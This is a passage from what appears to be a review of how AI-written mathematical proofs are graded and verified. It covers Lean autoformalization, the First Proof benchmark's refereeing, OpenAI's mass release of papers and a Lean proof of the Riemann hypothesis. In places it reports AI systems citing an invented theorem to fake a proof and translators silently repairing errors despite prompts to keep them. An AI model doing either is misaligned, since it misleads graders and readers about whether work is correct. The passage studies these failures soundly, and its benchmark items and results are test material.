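The combined method makes accepted statements more trustworthy on all three sets, but it also flags many more correct statements. That may be reasonable if an expert can review the flagged statements. But the "correct" labels in these sets are not always right. When Mei and Douglas had experts review the flags in Zhang and colleagues' set, 61 of the statements labelled correct had a defect in the translation or the source.

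One case shows why the vacuity check is useful. The original theorem lists the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version instead assumed a complete list in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so the list could have no first entry. Since anything follows from contradictory assumptions, Lean accepted a proof of the theorem. Every model judge had called the translation faithful.

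In another case, the translation was faithful but the source was wrong. It claimed that for any suitable function f, a single constant C satisfies

|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ/(k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹,

where k runs from 0 to m, for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. If f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, this becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant satisfies as z approaches 0. Only the numerical check found this. A failed formalization would have reflected a real error in the mathematics, but the model judges gave no hint of it.

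An author can also learn to read the Lean statement. Mitchell Taylor reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that about ten hours of classes were enough to check that models had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. The 11 mistakes in the Annals statements suggest that careful human reading works best alongside other checks.

### Direct comparisons with expert verdicts

Few studies compare informal grades directly with the results of later formal checks. In one of them, *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts also judged all 137 proofs, mostly in linear algebra and optimization, from a study with 23 participants.

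The experts found 56 proofs fully correct. LeanSide reported an error in 11 of these and marked another four as incomplete, so its verdict differed from theirs on 27% of them. It very rarely accepted a bad proof. Most of its false alarms arose because its library had no suitable lemma for an unusual step, or because a student had not said what kind of object a symbol represented. Those failures were not evidence that the experts had graded wrongly.

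In the same study, the translator changed the student's meaning in 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 wrong ones (about 19%). Often a student had left out a transpose, so the sizes of two matrices didn't match. Lean would not accept the step as written, and the translator fixed it to make the code compile. It did this despite being prompted to preserve mistakes, so a system designed only to produce a finished proof might repair many more.

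Better translators may make this problem worse. *FaithformBench* (2026) tested eight systems on 12,784 reasoning steps and versions of them with deliberate errors. Among the four models trained specifically for translation, those better at formalizing correct reasoning were also more likely to silently correct errors. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, since both tasks involve finding a version that Lean will accept.

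Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tried to prevent such repairs from affecting the verdict. Their system divides a proof into small steps, translates doubtful ones into Lean, and gives each translation a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning.

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. If a translation preserves the conclusion but only half the premises, and its overall meaning scores 0.8, the result is √0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.57. A translation that scores too low goes back for revision, and if it still fails, the system treats the step as undecided. It does the same when Lean runs out of time. The step counts as refuted only if Lean proves its negation or finds a counterexample.

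Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad proofs in which experts had marked the first error, if there was one:

| Method | Correct verdict on the proof | Also finds the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| Small steps, without Lean | 88.6% | 75.7% |
| Small steps and faithful Lean evidence | 93.7% | 81.4% |
| The same with a looser faithfulness requirement | 86.3% | 70.9% |

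With the looser requirement, the grader did slightly worse with Lean evidence than without it. The full method also raised the share of correct verdicts on 200 university-level proofs from 87.0% to 92.5%. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote all the proofs, and the errors of current models may be harder to isolate in a single step.

### Errors found by formalizing papers

Formalizing papers has also exposed errors that readers had missed. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran Theo on five papers from the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading computer science conference, and on two OpenAI manuscripts. Theo found a gap in a proof in one of the conference papers but still formally proved the paper's main theorem, so the gap was apparently repairable.

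Theo's success with the other papers doesn't show that their written proofs had no gaps. Before translating an argument, Theo has a model criticise it and rewrites any passages that raise questions. Human experts confirmed that the Lean versions preserved the papers' strategies, but Theo could have filled in missing steps without changing those strategies.

Authors can also use informal review and Lean together on their own papers. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that first reviews a paper in ordinary language and suggests repairs, then formalizes it in Lean. The system consults the author if a statement is ambiguous or a repair would substantially change a main result. Its developers used it to find and close gaps in three of their own papers. Because the author wants a correct paper rather than a verdict on the first draft, Lean helps even if the translation doesn't match the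 original proof.

The larger projects of 2026 could supply many more comparisons. *Paper2Lean* (2026) formalized 20 research papers in optimization, and Hales reports that a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks. But a project's finished Lean code doesn't show how often graders were wrong about the original proofs. To measure that, researchers would need to record a grade for every proof before translating it, keep the failed attempts, and note each repair.

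The audit of the Annals statements comes closer to an error rate for published work, although it covers only the statements of theorems. Seven of the 50 papers left out an assumption without which the theorem as written was false. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would probably have supplied them without noticing. A grader should reject all seven papers under D'Alessandro's standard, by which even a trivial fault is fatal if the argument is incorrect as stated, but most would need only minor revisions under the First Proof rule.

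## Blind refereeing of AI proofs in the First Proof benchmarks

First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Eleven mathematicians started it in February 2026, using small results they had needed in their own work. A system is unlikely to have seen the unpublished proofs in training, and the organisers have a human solution to compare with each attempt. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, limits the test to the last stage of research, when the question and the framework are already settled.

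### February: ten problems and no official grades

The organisers posted ten problems with encrypted solutions on 5 February and released the solutions nine days later. Anyone could enter, and mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board instead of grading them formally. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that AI models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own trials, but only two were correct.

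OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that six had a high chance of being correct. The same day, mathematicians pointed out possible holes in at least one of the six. A month later the count was down to five, according to a second article, Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia seemed to have solved six, though experts still disagreed about one. Together the two companies had solved perhaps eight of the ten, some only partly. All these totals come from the informal opinions of mathematicians who read the proofs, and nobody was responsible for settling disputes.

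The organisers also found some of the proofs nearly impossible to vet, according to an account from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Journal referees often accept cited theorems and routine calculations without checking them.

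It was also unclear how much of the work the AI systems had done. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems the company used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts, so its five apparently correct proofs depended partly on human selection. Google's team said that no human had intervened, but the organisers could not verify this.

### June: how the refereeing worked

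For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited referees. Contributors supplied problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and an outside expert first refereed each human proof. The contributors also tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose. Each AI system then had 24 hours to work on all ten without human help. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level problems, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

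The organisers tested four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, which are code that calls a model many times: ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus (Princeton). ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem because of a technical failure, so there were 39 submissions.

Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. The editors gave the submissions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and sent each one to two or three referees, assigning more referees to proofs that looked intricate. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions but had to make their own judgements. The editors then read the reports and decided on one verdict for each submission.

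The animal names hid which system had written a proof, but every referee knew that the author was an AI. One referee, apparently Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the second problem, complained that a solution cited other people's papers and wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The referees' reports often compare a proof with the contributor's solution, an advantage that journal referees lack. They could immediately reject two Momus submissions that tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer.

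The referees had less time than journal referees, however. The 39 submissions received 100 recommendations, or about three per referee. If the referees worked eight-hour days at the meeting, they had about five hours for each report, compared with the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees spend on an average paper. The submissions were at most 12 pages long, which would have partly made up for the shorter time.

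### Minor or major revisions

Of the four possible verdicts, "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" counted as a pass, and "major revisions" and "reject" did not. For a proof with an error or gap, the line between passing and failing was therefore whether the referee would need to see the correction. Abouzaid and colleagues give several examples of how this worked:

- A referee found one step unclear in UCLA's solution to the second problem. The step turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, so the solution needed only minor revisions.
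- ProofCouncil had the right approach to the tenth problem, but a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix the write-up. This called for major revisions.
- ProofCouncil's solution to the eighth problem relied on a "fact" that it wrongly said was in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Two recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, and the editors rejected it.

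In the last case, a grader who asked only whether the missing claim was true might have passed the proof.

### How far the referees agreed

The editors' verdicts were as follows:

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
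| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Random differential equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattices | no answer | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7. Topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
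| Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed more than six. Momus may be better than its score suggests, because technical faults corrupted its run.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists every referee's recommendation. Comparing them gives these totals:

| Recommendations for the same submission | Submissions |
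|---|---|
| All the same | 30 |
| Flawless and minor revisions | 6 |
| Major revisions and reject | 2 |
| Minor and major revisions | 1 |

So the referees agreed on whether to pass 38 of the 39 submissions. Counting every pair of referees who read the same submission, they agreed on pass or fail 98% of the time, a kappa of about 0.95. They chose the same one of the four verdicts 82% of the time, a kappa of about 0.73. (The list gives one "flawless" for UCLA's first solution, while the published summary says all three referees wanted minor revisions, but this hardly changes the figures.)

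The referees agreed much more than the Loughborough mathematicians did, and more than graders do in most projects that collect expert grades. The shared rule about corrections and knowing the answers probably helped. Many of the failures were also easy to recognise, including several submissions that included an admission that they were incomplete. But the referees worked in the same building and sometimes discussed their verdicts. For example, they debated whether ProofCouncil's solution to the eighth problem deserved rejection or major revisions. They would therefore probably have agreed less often if each had worked alone.

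The referees split between pass and fail on only one solution, UCLA's proof for the topology problem. Two recommended minor revisions, which is a pass, and one recommended major revisions, which is a fail. The proof was correct, but it was far too long and relied heavily on the word "admissible" without defining it. The editors gave it minor revisions under their rule that bad writing alone can't fail a correct proof, so it could have failed under a different rule about exposition.

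### A pass for a partial answer

The third problem shows that a pass didn't always mean a complete solution. Suppose we toss several coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. The coins have weights that add up to 1, and we add the weights of those that land heads. The total is p on average. For which values of p is the total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

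The claim fails for p = 0.4. With three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, which has probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, suspected that the claim holds for every p up to 1/3, but had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive integer k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also showed that the claim fails for all p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions and judged the result for 2/k to be new.

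UCLA's system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to prove the claim for all p up to 1/3. Both relied on two lemmas that don't seem to be in the papers they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's. Momus proved the claim for p = 1/k but also conjectured that it holds for no other positive p, which ProofCouncil's result for p = 2/7 refutes. The referees rejected all three. They were right to prefer a smaller proven result to a larger unproven one, but ProofCouncil's six passes don't mean that it completely solved six problems.

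### Detailed routine steps and a missing hard step

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the AI solutions often covered routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the most difficult ones. For example, one of UCLA's proofs includes an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the eighth problem was clearly written and devoted a lot of space to the easy material, but the crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works in the field that had nothing to do with the claim.

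In the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the problem itself, so the submission proved nothing. All its referees noticed, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found no mistake in the deduction.

The error in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the fifth problem was subtler. The problem asks whether a randomly evolving curve can have more than one invariant distribution, meaning one that stays the same over time. ChatGPT cited a result as true for every starting curve, when it holds only for almost every one. The exceptions have probability zero under the known invariant distribution, but they could still give rise to a second one. For example, a process might stay at 0 if it starts there and otherwise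 never reach 0. The distribution that puts all probability on 0 is then a second invariant distribution, even if 0 has probability zero in the long run from every other start. The difference between "every" and "almost every" was therefore the main difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find this mistake.

Referees reported missing or incorrect references in more than half of the submissions. Some of these errors were harmless. ChatGPT's solution to the second problem cited the wrong source for a construction, and the referees let it pass because the reference was easy to correct. A grader can't tell whether a citation error is harmless without looking up the source and checking what it proves.

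### October: separate scores and negative marks

The problems in the third batch, in October 2026, had proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer had to receive the same verdict as one with a small error. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if its referees' average was at least 0.5, which allowed for minor, easily fixed errors.

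First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and the models they used:

| System | Main models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil passed two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but its run cost $1,888, about 50 times GPT-6 Astra's $36. A harness doesn't always improve a model, since MerLean passed fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. In June, UCLA's harness had passed five problems for $4,799, and its base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had passed the same number for $117.

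The separate scores show that correctness had improved more than writing. First Proof (2026) reports that referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions averaged a negative exposition score, although *From Solvers to Research* notes that four received full exposition marks.

Averaging can hide disagreement between referees, so the individual scores are more informative than the average when a result is disputed. If two referees give a proof 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the proof passes. If they give it 1 and −1, the average is 0, the same as for a blank page, although one of them thinks the proof is completely correct. With scores of 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails even though two of the three referees accepted it.

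### When a system should abstain

In June, the editors rejected both ChatGPT's solution with the invented theorem and a ProofCouncil solution to the same problem that made real progress and was clearly marked as incomplete. Under the October rules, the ProofCouncil solution would score 0 for correctness, the same as a blank page, and ChatGPT's could score −1.

Suppose a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −L, and the system believes its proof is correct with probability p. Its expected score from submitting is

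p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

The expected score is above 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong proof scores −1, the system should submit when p is above one half. If it scores −0.5, the threshold is one third. With no penalty, the system should submit whenever it has any chance of being right.

To use this rule, a system needs a good estimate of p, and its own grader may not provide one. With GPT-5.5's error rates on VerifierBench, submitting a proof the grader accepts earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average if half the candidates are valid, but −0.5 if only a tenth are. A system that trusts its grader equally in both cases will submit too many wrong proofs on hard problems.

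Siege was the only system that withheld any of its answers. It withheld five and passed three of the other five. If a pass scores 1, a failure −1 and a withheld answer 0, Siege's total is 3 − 2 = 1. MerLean passed four, but its total would be 4 − 6 = −2 if its other six submissions were all wrong proofs. Siege would then rank above MerLean, although the headline results put it below.

The number of problems passed works against the purpose of the negative marks. Submitting a bad proof can't lower that number, so a developer who cares only about it should tell the system to attempt every problem. Reporting the total score next to the number of passes would make abstaining worthwhile.

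### What ten problems can show

Ten problems are enough to separate very different systems. A system that solves 26% of such problems has only about a 5% chance of solving none of ten, so Humanize's true success rate is probably below that. But ten problems can't reliably separate ProofCouncil from GPT-6 Astra, because a system with a true success rate of 70% would solve nine or ten about 15% of the time. Each system also had only one run, and another run might have gone differently.

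These calculations treat the ten problems as a random sample, but the organisers chose them for variety, and in June they used only problems that several models had already failed to solve. The contributors' experience was a poor guide to what would be hard for AI systems. The sixth problem took its contributors four or five months, but two systems solved it flawlessly. Guth worked on the fourth problem for about two weeks at a third of full time, and no system came close to solving it. A different set of ten could easily have produced different totals.

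For the same reason, the batches are weak evidence of how fast AI systems are improving. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. OpenAI's total did rise from five to seven, but ProofCouncil's refereed total rose from six to nine. ProofCouncil's gain would be two only if its June total included the problem it failed to answer because of the technical fault. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* similarly gave the best June score as "six or seven". The problems and the scoring also changed, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the batches into one success rate.

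Having two or three referees makes an undetected error less likely, but how much less depends on whether they miss the same errors. The high agreement in June doesn't show whether they do, because referees also agree when they miss the same error.

The reports are useful for testing model graders mainly because they describe errors. Barkallah and colleagues removed one system's error-filled solutions and narrowed the set to 16, of which only three contained no errors. That is far too few to measure how often a grader rejects valid proofs.

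Other developers can try the problems once First Proof has published them, but the same referees don't review their solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its system, Ansatz, passed all ten June problems, with nine full solutions and a partial solution to the probability problem, but models reviewed these solutions. The paper also reports nine full solutions to the October problems, but a model graded these by comparing the statements Ansatz had recorded with the published answers, which doesn't test the proofs.

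The same paper shows why the choice of reviewer matters. In one version of the system, the agents that wrote the intermediate results also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh model then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The developers withdrew that version's claimed solution to the fifth June problem, reducing its total from seven to six.

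## How claimed AI solutions to open problems were checked

First Proof's organisers had human solutions to compare with the AI systems' attempts and had recruited referees. When an AI system claims to have solved an open problem, there is no known proof to compare with, and readers have to volunteer to check it. Besides checking whether the proof is valid, they have to find out whether it answers the intended question, whether somebody had already published the result, and whether people did much of the work that the announcement credits to the AI.

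### Erdős problems, old and new

Thomas Bloom's website, ErdosProblems.com, lists hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their posts. Someone who checked only the proofs could have accepted all ten without discovering that the solutions were already published.

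With Problem 124, the trouble was the statement, since Aristotle had proved something weaker than Erdős intended.

The AI solution to Erdős Problem 728 held up better. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. After a further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof on 6 January, and Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again the same day to simplify it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found at the time of writing. That qualification is sensible after the episode with GPT-5, because a search can't show that no earlier proof exists. The solution was autonomous in the sense that the AI systems supplied the mathematics, but people took the argument from one system to the other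 and decided when to try again.

The paper on Problem 728 translates a Lean proof into ordinary mathematical writing so that people can see how the argument works. Lean had already verified the theorem, so a mistake in the paper would not put the result in doubt.

Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that its system Aletheia had solved four Erdős problems autonomously. Aletheia's proof for one of them, Problem 1051, was informal, so trust in it depended on the people who had read it. *LeanMarathon* later turned the paper on that problem into 8,513 lines of Lean, with 111 lemmas and theorems.

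According to Lean's news page, DeepMind announced in May 2026 that AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for formal proofs, had autonomously solved nine Erdős problems. Lean checks these proofs, so a reader can concentrate on the formal statements and the literature.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The papers cover 372 problems, and accounts of the release sometimes give percentages of papers and sometimes percentages of problems. The figures for problems in this table come from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), *On mass-produced math*, with percentages converted to approximate numbers.

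| Unit | Total | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 722 | about 325 with some Lean code |
| Problems | 372 | about 234 that OpenAI claims to have solved fully, and about 100 solved in special cases |
| Problems | 372 | about 156 with a complete Lean proof |

Even the number of problems depends on how one groups the papers, and Quanta Magazine counts 377 results.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It published something on roughly 9% of them and claimed full solutions to about 6%, so someone or something must have separated the successes from the failures. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results, set up a procedure for revising papers, and formalized many of the proofs. It does not describe how OpenAI screened the informal proofs. *OpenAI Releases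 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the papers came with a warning that results without a formal proof might contain errors and that the amount of checking varied.

OpenAI's screening seems to have been fairly strict. If the model had written a plausible but invalid proof for each of the other 3,628 problems, and OpenAI had checked each proof once using a grader with GPT-5.5's leniency rate on VerifierBench (26.7%), about 970 invalid proofs would have passed. That is far more than the number of problems in the whole release. So OpenAI must have used a much stricter test, or the model must often have admitted failure, or both.

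### One sign error, three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers less than 24 hours after publishing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three addressed a special case of the Hodge conjecture, concerning "Weil classes" on certain eight-dimensional shapes.

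A wrong sign is often just a slip, but it can also invalidate a proof. Suppose an author constructs an object that exists only if two quantities sum to 0, and calculates them as x and −x. If the second quantity is really x, the sum is 2x, and the object doesn't exist unless x is 0. Correcting the sign doesn't repair the proof, because the construction depended on the mistake, so the author needs a new construction or a new proof.

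If two later papers take this object from the first paper, every line of their own reasoning may be correct, but they have nothing to apply it to. A referee who read only one of the later papers and trusted the citation would find no error. Splicing carries this risk for human authors too, but the risk is greater when a company publishes a batch of papers that rely on each other before outsiders have read any of them.

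None of the three papers had Lean code. If OpenAI had formalized the construction, Lean would have rejected the false cancellation, exposing the error before publication.

OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, lists the changes as repairs to proofs, corrections to statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an update to an outdated citation. Leech and colleagues say all 14 papers needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. That seems fair, although the list mixes fixes for mathematical errors with changes that a referee would call minor revisions.

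Together the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%. This is weak evidence of how many contain errors, because few people could have read much of the release in its first days. Five weeks later, Kevin Buzzard still counted only three retractions in a Xena Project post. That is encouraging, but it also depends on how many papers people had read closely. About 397 of the papers had no Lean code. If a third of them contained serious errors, as in the small sample of algebra papers that Lamport described, about 130 would be faulty. Finding only three retractions is compatible with that estimate but isn't evidence for it.

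### Which results have outsiders checked?

One of the best-checked results in the release is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann zeta function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. OpenAI's model proved, in a 199-page paper, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

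Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published a Lean proof and that someone outside the company repeated the check. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November confirmed the theorem a second time, because if every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8. That proof did not confirm OpenAI's 199-page argument, which could still contain a gap.

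The result on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions was less well supported when Leech and colleagues wrote about it on 10 October. The problem is whether some algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model's proof that no such algorithm exists is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed. If each of the three papers had a 90% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that all three were valid would be 0.9³ ≈ 73%. Checking only the main paper could raise that to at most 0.9² = 81%.

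Readers still had some checking to do when there was Lean code. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. On 12 November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet done all the necessary tests for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

A community project has begun to work through the papers by subject. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to improve OpenAI's write-ups, which they said could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They also asked for volunteers to review papers in particular fields. The project's stated aim is to improve the papers rather than to give a verdict on each one. But when Lamport rewrote proofs, he found errors that rereading had not revealed, so volunteers who carefully rewrite an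 argument may find some too. Volunteers will choose what to work on first according to their interests, so an error in an obscure paper could go unnoticed for a long time.

Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. 金融界 quotes a statement by 人类数学协会 (roughly, the Human Mathematics Association), an independent group of professional mathematicians. The group argued that publishing more than 700 papers at once was a display of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomed scrutiny and, as in any iterative research process, would correct errors promptly and withdraw papers it couldn't repair. Individual mathematicians also post preprints with mistakes and correct them later, but they don't post hundreds in a day, and they normally have colleagues in the same narrow field who will read their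 work.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note. The Lean code also proved a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. There was no informal proof, so readers of informal mathematics had almost nothing to check.

People did have to read the statement. Mathlib had contained one for some time, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number s,

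if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 excludes a point where the zeta function is undefined, so it doesn't weaken the hypothesis. The formal statement includes it because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib therefore assigns the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1.

Everything else was work for computers. In Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a mathematician at MIT published the results of these checks on the day of the announcement:

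| What could have gone wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the code doesn't work | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Someone has altered Mathlib, and with it the meaning of the statement | Compare its 8,322 files with the official copies | Identical |
| The proof assumes something extra | List the axioms it uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The code proves a different theorem | Compare it with a separate file that contains only the statements and imports only Mathlib | Match |
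| The proof exploits a bug in one kernel | Run it through independently written kernels | Accepted |

One of the independent kernels checked the proof in less than four minutes on a powerful computer. Other programs were slower. Two older checkers stopped because they didn't support a type of definition that the proof uses, and a third reached its default time limit on five modules but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. None of these programs found an error. As with failed translations into Lean, a program's failure to check a proof doesn't mean the proof is incorrect.

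Michael Rubinstein ran a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo and got the same answer (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein also searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. By the afternoon of 21 November, dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent.

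Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. Claude ran the checking programs but did not judge the proof itself, which would have been worrying. Sutherland published the files, logs and instructions so that others could run the same programs without Claude. The checks also used an exported copy of the proof that contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere with the checkers.

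Twelve referees spent about four years checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. The Riemann proof is much longer, but its length mattered little because nobody had to decide which steps were routine enough to skip.

### What people still don't have

The available informal explanation is far from a complete proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It relies on the Lean code for part of the argument.

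A grader who treated the guide as an informal proof would have to call it incomplete. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because the guide explains a proof that Lean has already checked. Its gaps show how far mathematicians were from understanding the proof when they accepted it. Alpöge expected somebody to simplify the argument drastically, and Rubinstein's page includes a check of a shortened Lean proof dated 25 November.

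Alpöge also played a larger part in the work than OpenAI did in most of its October results. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge used expert knowledge to get closer to the result over repeated attempts with Claude, whereas OpenAI's model usually received one simple prompt. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result was an exception that did not come from its standard procedure. The company released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders have few ways to check how the others were produced. A kernel cannot check this, because identical proofs may have been produced in very different ways.

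Some people do not accept that a proof nobody understands is a proof. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year before the announcement that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a proof, because the purpose of a proof is to produce understanding. Cutts also estimates that just reading the 17 million lines would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days.

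In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects to calling OpenAI's problems "solved" on the day the company released the papers. Friedman argues that to know a theorem in the full sense, mathematicians must study the proof and try to doubt it. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority.

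If this is a claim about validity, it would also count against ordinary mathematical practice. Most mathematicians accept theorems outside their own field because a referee or a trusted colleague has accepted them, which is also an appeal to authority. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean check, while repeating a referee's work takes an expert days and may produce a different opinion. Friedman is more convincing about what skeptical questions are for. A teacher who challenges a student's true claim is trying to sharpen the student's understanding, and a kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't do that.

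### Too many papers and too few referees

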